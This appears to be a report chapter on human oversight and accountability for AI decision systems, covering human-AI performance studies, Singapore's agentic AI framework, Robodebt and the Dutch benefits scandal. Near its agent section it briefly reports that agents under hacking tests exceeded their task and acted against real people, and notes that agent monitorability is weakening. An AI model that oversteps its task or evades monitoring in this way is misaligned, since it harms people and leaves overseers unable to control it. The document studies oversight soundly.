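*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the lending officer does.

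The results are expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). For tasks in which people chose between set options, the shortfall was 0.27.

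The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. The percentages of correct answers on two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the difference.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
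| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference came from how people used it. With the birds, people corrected far more mistakes than they introduced, but with the hotel reviews they introduced more than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which is consistent with these figures.

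This is a problem for anyone who relies on human review, since organisations often buy a system because it outperforms their staff. The right comparison also depends on whether the bank could let the tool decide alone. If law or ethics rules that out, the bank should compare officers who have the tool with officers who don't, and the tool usually helps. If full automation is an option, the officers may be making the bank's decisions less accurate than the tool's would be.

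In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combinations scored 0.35 below the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The confidence intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so the shortfall has not clearly grown, but more capable AI has not removed it either. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each automated stage, and experiments that measure the AI alone may differ from the rest.

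Some of the detailed findings support defenders of oversight. In the 2026 sample, giving people and AI different parts of a task was associated with better results on both comparisons. The 2024 sample had only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant. The evidence on explanations is mixed. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in the 2024 sample, but explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 sample. These are associations across very different experiments, so they don't prove that dividing tasks or adding explanations causes better results. They do suggest that an organisation may gain more by changing what people are asked to do than by urging them to check harder.

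These findings don't settle the dispute about bad design, because the averages come from tasks that researchers chose, performed by doctors, students and paid online workers, and don't cover long-term effects such as loss of skill. They therefore can't show whether reviewers with enough time, information and authority would stay accurate after months of routine work. Because they are averages, a reviewer who prevented one disaster and caused ten trivial mistakes would also score badly. The sceptics are right that adding a person to a good system does not generally make it more accurate, but researchers have mostly not tested whether better working conditions would change that.

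### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias lowers c, the share of errors that reviewers correct. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, says this bias is especially likely when a system has been reliable in the past. Reviewers therefore find it harder to catch the remaining errors of a system with a good record.

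But automation bias alone cannot explain why combinations do worse than a good AI system. A reviewer who approves everything has a c and an f of zero, and leaves the number of errors unchanged. The bank would pay for a useless check and might mistake it for a safeguard, but its decisions would be as accurate as the tool's. Officers can do worse than the tool only if they overrule it when it is right.

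Vaccaro and colleagues cite research finding that people sometimes treat an AI system's suggestions as firm guidance without looking further, and sometimes ignore good suggestions because they dislike automation. Too much trust is harmful when the person would have done better alone, as when a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis for the system's wrong one.

Warning staff not to trust the system may therefore backfire. If the warning makes officers overturn more recommendations of every kind, c and f both rise, and with a 2% error rate the harm from the rise in f far outweighs the benefit from the rise in c. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists relying too much on a system's output among the things overseers should be aware of, but not relying too little. Useful training would teach officers to recognise the kinds of case the tool gets wrong, but someone must first find out what those are.

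### Overseers in hiring and lending

Preventing discrimination is a common reason for requiring human oversight, but average accuracy is a poor measure of whether overseers do this. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested it with an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated. The researchers also held interviews and workshops with participants and experts on fair AI.

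EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, reported that professionals overseeing AI systems were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, and that their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The team concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

In an earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, so this was not a simple case of automation bias. The two accounts are compatible if people gave limited weight to both systems, in which case the problem was that they did not distinguish between them. If reviewers overturn wrong recommendations exactly as often as right ones, c equals f, and the condition for useful review becomes p > 1 − p. Such reviewers would help only if the system were wrong more than half the time. This calculation matches the experiment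 only loosely, because the experiment compared two systems and a discriminatory system can still be right about many applicants.

Using the fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Changing the system therefore reduced bias where human oversight had not, but only in part, because people still made the final choice. Having an AI system did not change how much participants' decisions reflected their own preferences.

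An experiment of this kind tests people who judge individual cases, where discrimination is hard to see. An officer reviewing one refused applicant often can't tell whether the tool would have approved the same person with a different nationality. Someone comparing approval rates for thousands of applicants has a much better chance of spotting discrimination. The results are strong evidence against relying on case-by-case review to prevent discrimination, but they don't show that a manager with those statistics and the power to suspend the tool would fail too.

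There is still little research on this question. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies of hiring compare the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by people with AI. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, recommended testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm or makes outcomes worse. This is close to Green's position. The arithmetic supports checking whether oversight makes outcomes worse, because a test that counted only the errors reviewers caught would have approved the reviewers who raised total errors from 200 to 414.

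### When the system outperforms its reviewers

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step, whereas most medical AI looks at all the information at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask, which tests to order and how to revise the diagnosis as results arrive.

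Microsoft's AI diagnostic system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Suppose a hospital asked those physicians to review the system's diagnoses of the difficult cases. The system is wrong in 17% of them, so the review would reduce errors only if the share of wrong diagnoses that physicians corrected were nearly five times the share of correct diagnoses that they overturned. Correcting an error is also harder than noticing one, because the physician has to find the right diagnosis among many possibilities. If physicians could do that for 36% of the system's errors, they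 would have to overturn less than about 7% of its correct diagnoses for the review to help. The 36% figure is probably too high, because the cases the system got wrong may be the hardest. If physicians simply replaced the system's diagnoses with their own, accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%.

Microsoft's study did not test how well physicians oversee the system. It compared the system with individual physicians working on simulated cases without specialist teams, and it did not measure patient outcomes. The company plans a study at a Boston hospital in which researchers will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent ones, but that study will not measure oversight either.

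Worse performers can still contribute if they make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups of people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals alone or AI alone, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. Groups with several of each were the most accurate.

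This conflicts with the meta-analyses less than it may seem to, because combining several independent opinions differs from letting one person overrule a machine. Combining opinions works best if doctors form theirs before they see the model's, and it uses disagreement as information. A hospital could apply the same idea more cheaply by ordering another test or asking a specialist when a physician's diagnosis differs from the system's. A mistaken objection would then waste time and money, but it would not immediately replace a right answer with a wrong one.

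### What oversight can still add

A person can know when to stop a system without being better than it at individual decisions. The bank's operations manager might judge credit risk less accurately than the tool but still notice that refusals of self-employed applicants doubled on the day of an update. The manager can then suspend the tool for that group while the vendor investigates. This kind of oversight requires good statistics and the authority to act on them, but it avoids second-guessing thousands of correct decisions.

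People can also handle cases that the system's makers did not anticipate. HIIG, a German internet and society research institute, concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The officer's advantage may come from more information rather than better judgement. An officer who telephones the electrician can learn why the deposits are irregular, but the tool has only the deposits. The bank still has to identify the ambiguous cases, and a tool that gives a wrong answer with high confidence won't flag it for review. Complaints help the bank find these mistakes, because applicants who take the trouble to send two years of tax returns are more likely to have been wrongly refused than applicants chosen at random.

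A third reason for oversight is legitimacy, which would remain a reason even if oversight never improved a decision. People may reasonably want a human being to hear them before a bank or a government agency refuses them something important, and to explain the refusal. No experiment on accuracy can refute this argument, but it doesn't justify advertising the reviewer as a safeguard against errors. If reviewers are there mainly to listen and explain, the organisation needs another way to find mistakes, such as testing the system and auditing samples of its decisions. A hearing would also do little for legitimacy if the reviewer had no power to change anything.

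### AI agents that take many steps

Each example so far has involved one recommendation and one review. An AI agent, however, plans and carries out a series of actions, such as searching files, writing to a database or sending messages, to reach a goal. Small risks add up over the series. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one serious mistake is about 40%.

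Suppose the bank uses an agent to help customers who have fallen behind on their loans. The agent reads each customer's file, checks their income, works out a new repayment plan, updates the account and sends an email. An officer who had to approve 50 steps in each of 20 cases a day would receive 1,000 requests. Spending 30 seconds on each would take more than eight hours, and about 990 would need no correction. Few people could keep reading such requests carefully.

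Singapore's framework addresses this problem. The government launched it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA issued an expanded version in May after comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It describes four levels of human involvement, and the table shows how these apply to the bank's agent.

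| Level | What the person does | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | Officer approves each search, edit and email |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | Officer approves changes to an account and can finish the case personally |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or handles failures | Officer approves only reductions above a set amount |
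| Agent operates, human observes | Gives no approvals, but may audit afterwards | Officer checks a sample of completed cases |

IMDA recommends checkpoints rather than continuous approval. An agent would need approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data or making a payment, and when it does something unusual. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain price. If the agent needed approval before changing an account and again before emailing the customer, the bank's officer would get 40 requests a day and have about ten minutes for each.

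IMDA advises keeping requests to human reviewers short and stating the risk, because a reviewer may not be able to make sense of a long technical log. For a complex task, it may be better to let the reviewer edit the agent's plan before work starts. The reviewer can then catch a mistake that no single step would reveal, such as a sensible series of actions on the wrong customer's account.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, contributed an example from its coding agent. The agent can read files without approval but needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. An organisation can relax the rules for a prototype and tighten them for a project with sensitive data. The aim is to reduce fatigue by asking less often about harmless actions. The example describes how the controls work but gives no figures on how many mistakes engineers catch. Most of the framework,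 which collects current practice, also lacks such figures.

IMDA also wants organisations to check whether oversight is still working. It suggests tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may mean they are rubber-stamping. These measures can help flag problems, but they make poor targets. In the earlier example, the harmful reviewers overturned 3.7% of decisions, while perfect reviewers would have overturned 2%. A manager who judged them by override rates alone would have preferred the reviewers who doubled the errors. Testing reviewers with planted errors, as the EDPS recommends, would measure oversight better, especially if the test also included correct actions that looked odd.

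Because people cannot watch everything, the framework adds automated monitoring, including agents that monitor other agents. If no supervisor can be reached, the system should refuse the action by default. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

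Limits on what an agent can do matter more when human overseers may miss its errors. IMDA prefers controls built into the surrounding system to instructions the agent is supposed to follow, especially for risky actions. If a bank's agent has no access to the function that closes accounts, nobody has to notice and stop it from closing one. These limits also remove some of the convenience the bank bought the agent for.

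### Who answers for what an agent does

Under Singapore's framework, the organisations that deploy agents, and the people in them, remain accountable for what the agents do. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations are legally accountable for their agents' actions anyway. A company therefore can't excuse itself on the grounds that its agent acted independently.

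IMDA divides the work inside the organisation among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they can reach. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, security teams protect them from attack, and users follow the rules and report problems. PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, applied a similar division to an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for responsible use and for ensuring appropriate oversight. The team that built the agent manages changes to the model, and specialists check the drafts before relying on them.

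This division is fair only if the specialists have time to check the drafts, and an agent that writes a draft in seconds can produce more than they can review. The owner should therefore be accountable for how many drafts each reviewer receives.

Someone should also be accountable for the agent's permissions. If an engineer relaxes the approval rules for a project and the agent then damages important files, the engineer should explain that choice, and whoever allowed engineers to relax the rules on a project with important files should explain why they did so. The bank's log should therefore record who set the agent's limits as well as who approved its actions. It should also record the actions themselves, because IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

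Like other AI systems, an agent may depend on several suppliers. IMDA advises organisations to set terms for security, performance and data protection in their contracts, and to ask suppliers for features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools it uses. If a supplier won't provide them, the organisation should consider another supplier or give the agent less access.

In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents it was testing for hacking ability had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind, then restricted the agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of the work around the start of October. The institute had not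 intended the agents' actions, but it had to answer for them. It had chosen to give the agents internet access, and it could explain and change that choice.

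## Whether the people responsible are in fact called to account

The accountability principle assumes that people take more care over an AI system when they know they will have to answer for it, and that if the system still does harm, somebody will question them and they will face consequences. Psychologists have tested the first assumption in experiments. The best evidence on the second comes from inquiries into two automated government schemes that went badly wrong, one in Australia and one in the Netherlands.

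### Does expecting to answer make people check?

In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, checked the aid more and made fewer mistakes. People who argue that accountability reduces automation bias usually cite this result.

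This result did not fully carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Pilots are also already accountable for every flight, so an experimenter's instruction may add little.

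In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tried something similar with AI in hiring. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. The dashboard misjudged three applicants for each job, and participants could discover this only by opening the more detailed pages. One group learned that errors were possible. Another learned that EU data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

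The second group reported feeling more responsible, but checked no more than a control group and made no better choices. The warning about errors worked somewhat better. In the first task, people who received it opened about 15 of the most detailed pages on average, against 8 in the control group. They also rated their own decisions more highly, although those decisions were no more accurate. Every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five on the task, so there was little room for improvement. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

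Other small experiments were more encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources alongside an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent. They also took more time, which could be a sign of care.

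The older research would predict these mixed results. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed studies of many kinds of judgement and found that accountability reduces bias under some conditions, has no effect under others and makes bias worse under still others. Government Executive (2017) describes the helpful conditions as quite specialised: people expect to answer to an audience they respect, they don't know what that audience thinks, and they aren't under pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

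When people know what their audience wants to hear, the easiest course is to say it. *Do the Right Thing* found that, in a simulated meeting, accountability did not always lead advertising agency staff to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would accept. Few workplaces meet the conditions under which accountability helps. The bank's lending officer answers to a head of consumer lending who chose the scoring tool and presumably likes it. An officer who expects to defend each decision to that manager has a reason to agree with the tool. An independent reviewer with no stake in the tool would be a better audience.

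Pressure can also make judgement worse. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) cites a survey of business managers in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led to less appropriate reliance on AI. However, the survey relied on the managers' own accounts of their behaviour.

Rewards and feedback may do more than a reminder of responsibility. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, researchers gave half of 450 participants a 20-cent bonus and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Those participants rejected faulty AI advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for those who got neither. Because the bonus and feedback were given together, the experiment can't show which one mattered. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), based on an experiment with 180 people,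 likewise identifies badly designed incentives as a cause of relying too much on AI.

The cost of checking also matters. In an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, managers reviewed five documents that contained planted errors. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports that in the control group, 98% asked for a further review when it was free, but only 45% did when it carried a cost. Some managers were told that an unnamed AI tool had produced the documents, and others were told that it was an AI team member called Alex-3. Across all 813 reliable responses, the description made little difference. But managers whose companies already described AI as an employee checked Alex-3's work 16% less intensively than the unnamed tool's. This subgroup result needs to be replicated, but it suggests that a company can weaken accountability just by describing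 AI as an employee.

No experiment has yet settled how accountability affects people who work with AI every day. A trial registered as *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) will test whether being accountable for an AI tool's errors changes how much people rely on it. The trial is due to finish in December 2027.

### Answering for the process or for the result

Experiments may have produced different results partly because people had to answer for different things. Under process accountability, people explain how they reached a decision, whatever the outcome. Under outcome accountability, others judge them only by the result.

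Laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes experiments in which process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities better and give up failing projects sooner. One explanation is that people feel less stress when they know a defensible method will protect them, so they can concentrate on the method, whereas people judged only by results worry about things they can't control. Outcome accountability also gives no guidance on method, since officers told to stop refusing good applicants aren't told what to look for in a file.

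Kupfer and colleagues suggest that their instruction may have failed because it made people responsible for the outcome of the decision. That explanation doesn't fit the design very well, since participants expected to be questioned about their reasoning. The law they were shown also required them to verify the dashboard's ratings but did not explain how.

Patil and colleagues warn that the laboratory results may not apply to organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which methods their evaluators would approve of, so they had to think of objections for themselves. Organisations usually publish the approved method, so employees can tick each box and say after a failure that they did everything required. Process accountability also feels different coming from a manager who seems to think the staff are incompetent than from a curious interviewer, and participants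 in the experiments may have been treated unusually politely.

A much longer experiment supported holding people accountable for outcomes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different forms of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could update their answers over time. Some were accountable for how well they followed guidelines on good forecasting, while others received the same guidelines but were accountable for their accuracy.

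Forecasters who had to answer for their accuracy and forecasters who had to answer for their process both forecast better than people who were not accountable. The accuracy group did best, and its lead over the process group grew with time, probably because its members could drop guidelines that weren't working. But the process group shared its knowledge more usefully, and people who read its explanations became more accurate. A third group, which answered for both, was more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

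In the tournament everyone eventually found out whether each forecast was right, but a bank often doesn't find out whether a loan decision was. If an officer approves a bad loan, the bank learns of it when the borrower stops paying, but if the officer refuses a good applicant, the bank usually never learns that the applicant would have repaid. An officer judged by results would therefore be faulted only for bad approvals, and could avoid them by refusing more people. It makes more sense to have officers explain how they reviewed each file, and to hold the head of consumer lending accountable for results that the bank can measure across thousands of files, including complaints and audited samples of refusals. Australia's finance regime, which requires executives to take reasonable steps, is mostly process accountability, so its regulators need to watch for steps that executives take only for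 show.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme under which the Australian Government claimed debts from welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. It applied fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the sense of Principle 8. It also began four years before the government published the AI Ethics Principles in November 2019, the same month it stopped relying on the scheme's central method. Robodebt therefore can't show whether the principle works, but it shows what can happen when an automated system causes widespread harm and the senior people in charge are easy to identify.

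The central method was income averaging. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only the total an employer had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. The program divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Averaging a year's income over 26 fortnights works for someone with a steady wage but fails for almost everyone else. Suppose a shop worker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000 in total, then lost the job and went on benefits. For the next 13 fortnights, the worker correctly reported earning nothing. Averaging assigns $1,000 of income to every fortnight, so the worker appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits.

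For years, officials had compared tax and welfare records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Staff looked into roughly 20,000 cases a year and could ask an employer for pay records. From 2016 an online system did most of this work, sending about 20,000 letters a week at its peak. Recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes by finding payslips several years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce the records, the system calculated a debt from the averaged figures. The government had removed the step where a person would have noticed that the shop worker had been unemployed. It later brought staff back into parts of the process but kept the averaging.

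When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid another $112 million under the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation. These sums leave out much of the harm. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

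The scheme lasted more than four years although several people had recognised the problem. In 2014, before it began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that this use of averaged income was not consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention that new legislation would be needed. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal overturned debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions, so individual applicants won their cases while the scheme continued. The government conceded that averaged debts were unlawful only when a recipient, Deanna Amato, took it to the Federal Court in 2019.

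The tribunal was a forum in Bovens's sense, but a very limited one. It could make the department justify one person's debt, and could cancel that debt itself, but it could not make a department head explain why the department kept issuing the same kind of debt to other people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had the power to compel witnesses and documents. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She traced how the Cabinet proposal came to omit the legal advice, and criticised senior officials and several ministers by name. She found that Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. In a sealed chapter, Holmes recommended referring certain people for civil or criminal action.

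The Australian Public Service Commission then investigated whether officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. In September 2024 it announced that 12 current and former officials had broken it 97 times in total. It named two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both of whom had headed the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme. The commission could impose sanctions only on people who still worked in the public service, and the most senior had left.

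In June 2024, the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided not to investigate six referrals from the royal commission. Its inspector found that the decision was tainted because the head of the anti-corruption commission, who had a connection with one of the six people referred, had not sufficiently withdrawn from the matter. In February 2025, more than ten years after the first legal warning, the anti-corruption commission announced that it would investigate the referrals.

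The people at the top were easy to identify, because each department had a secretary and a minister whose names were public throughout. But nobody had both the power and the information to question them while the scheme was running. The commission later used emails and draft documents to work out who had known what. By then, the consequences were mostly bad publicity for people who had moved on, and taxpayers were paying the compensation.

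### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal involved a system closer to modern AI. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud in claiming childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and one of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch scheme had officials review the applications that received high scores. But Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why the model had given an application a high score, which made it harder to review fairly.

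The model was one cause among several. A better model would have sent fewer innocent parents to the fraud teams, but it would not have changed how those teams treated them. The tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit for a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The courts reviewed these cases and had the power to stop the practice, but the highest administrative court upheld the tax authority's reading until 2019.

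Political consequences came faster than in Australia. A parliamentary committee published a damning report in December 2020, and the whole government resigned the next month. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, then won the election and stayed in office. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had used nationality, so one public body paid another. Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against the authority or its officials.

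A scandal may make other officials more careful. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* tested whether people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, which it calls selective adherence. The effect appeared among 904 participants, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert, but not among 1,345 civil servants who took part shortly after the benefits scandal. The scandal might explain the difference, but so might the civil servants' training and experience, and the study can't separate these explanations. It found no automation bias in either group.

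Handing a decision to an algorithm does not seem to protect a government agency from public blame. *Algorithmic Discrimination in Public Service Provision* (2025) found that citizens held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person, but less responsible if an outside company had developed the algorithm. An agency could therefore avoid some blame by buying a system instead of building one, although its officials would understand the purchased system less well.

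Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are better evidence of how accountability fails than of how often it fails. Investigators could read internal documents and question witnesses under oath. But the two cases are famous because they went so wrong, and a system that an accountable official stopped in time would not lead to a royal commission. In both countries the harm continued for years after the first warnings, and the people affected had to do much of the work of exposing it.

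### What organisations say they do

Most organisations never face an inquiry, so researchers have to ask them what they do. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2023), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers between February and April 2021 at CSIRO, the agency that had produced the first draft of Australia's principles. Each participant received a summary of the eight principles and discussed the three or four most relevant to their work. Accountability came up in 13 interviews, compared with 19 for reliability, 18 for transparency and 17 for privacy.

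The participants disagreed about whether developers should answer for what happens after they hand a system over. One thought that "the creator of technology is as responsible" as the people who decide how to use it. Another argued that this did not apply to projects still in research and development. A third said that whether a system worked in ten years' time was outside the developers' control and "we shouldn't really care about it". All three positions are compatible with Principle 8, because it makes people accountable for their own phase without specifying how long a developer's phase lasts.

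Some had good reasons to worry about losing control. One had built a system to make recommendations according to criteria agreed with a client, then found that the client was ignoring the recommendations and using other criteria. If the client had presented those decisions as the system's, the developer could have been blamed for choices the system never made. Another pointed out that investigating a failure may require sensitive information that a company or individual won't share. An organisation that has promised privacy to its data providers and accountability to everyone else may therefore find after an accident that it can't keep both promises.

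Participants thought of accountability mainly as being able to explain results, test systems and keep logs. For academic researchers, it also meant publishing work that others could reproduce. Indigenous partners in one project instead expected to benefit from the process of building the system, for instance by gaining digital skills, as well as from the result. These expectations are sensible, but most concern preparing to answer questions, and only some involve a forum that asks them.

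The interviews help show how developers interpret the principle, but they can't show how common each view is. All the participants worked for one research agency and had either volunteered or been recommended by earlier participants. Staff at a bank that buys its AI from a vendor would probably have different worries.

The Responsible AI Index, a recurring survey of Australian organisations, covers many more employers. On average, 78% of them agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put the matching practices in place. Agreeing requires no action, so the gap is not surprising. The 29% figure may still be too high, because organisations report on themselves, and a manager can truthfully report having a register that nobody updates.

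One reason for the gap may be a lack of practical help. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) compared 100 sets of AI principles from 29 countries with 121 attempts, from only 14 countries, to put such principles into practice. The attempts included 28 pieces of software and 26 guidelines, but only ten training courses and six checklists. Tidjon and Khomh concluded that organisations lack effective tools and practical training. Their count does not show whether anyone used what was on offer.

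Audits give better evidence than surveys because auditors can ask to see the documents. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported on the tax office's use of AI. It judged the tax office's AI governance only partly effective, and found that about three-quarters of the models in use had no completed data ethics assessment, although the tax office's own rules required one. The tax office is a large agency with many specialists, so smaller agencies may well do worse, but one audit can't establish that.

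Federal agencies must have accountable officials and publish statements about how they use AI. An outsider can check whether a statement exists and which official it lists. To find out whether the official does the job, someone would need to know which systems the official has delayed, changed or stopped, and whether anyone has asked why the others went ahead.

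## Whether accountability needs binding law

Australian government policy requires federal agencies to name accountable officials, and the law requires banks to register accountable executives. A retailer or software company that uses AI has neither duty, and nobody can penalise it just for ignoring Principle 8. Critics say that a principle nobody can enforce does not create accountability. Defenders of voluntary rules reply that such rules can be introduced sooner than laws, are easier to correct, and often become the basis for later laws.

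### The case against relying on principles

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known version of the criticism in 2019, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. Medical ethics also rests on a few broad principles, and Mittelstadt asked why they work better there. Doctors share an aim with their patients and owe them duties that can override an employer's interests. They also have a long professional tradition and tested ways of applying principles to cases, such as hospital ethics committees. A doctor who ignores the rules can lose their licence or be sued. AI developers mostly lack these conditions. They work for companies that have duties to shareholders, and no professional board can bar them from practising.

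The lack of sanctions affects Principle 8 most directly, because Bovens's definition of accountability includes a forum and possible consequences, and the principle provides neither. But the medical comparison doesn't suggest replacing principles with law, because medicine uses both, and its licensing boards and courts enforce its principles.

Clarke made a similar complaint about the Australian text, scoring it against a list of 50 principles and giving it a "Bad Fail". The EU expert group's guidelines were also voluntary but covered 37 of the 50, so the score reflects what a text includes and is little evidence of whether it needs legal force. Clarke argues separately for regulation, on the grounds that people will trust AI only if organisations prove trustworthy, which requires a credible regulatory framework and the enforcement of at least some baseline standards. Clarke also feared that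 the Australian principles would do harm, because companies could defend dangerous uses of AI by pointing to the government's own guidelines.

### The case for starting with voluntary rules

Voluntary rules are quick to write. Australia went from draft to final principles in seven months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but most of its rules for high-risk systems still do not apply. Voluntary rules are also easy to change. The OECD rewrote its accountability principle at a single ministerial meeting, whereas the EU had to pass amending legislation to move a deadline.

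Non-binding principles can also shape later law. The EU experts' requirement of human agency and oversight came five years before Article 14 of the AI Act made oversight a legal duty. The Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's.

Courts may use voluntary rules even if legislators never make them binding. The National AI Centre warns that poor risk management could amount to negligence if it causes foreseeable harm. If an AI system injured someone and nobody at the company was responsible for testing it, the victim's lawyers could point out that government guidance had recommended naming such a person since 2025. Guidance doesn't bind a court, so the company wouldn't necessarily lose on that basis, but it would need to explain why it hadn't named anyone.

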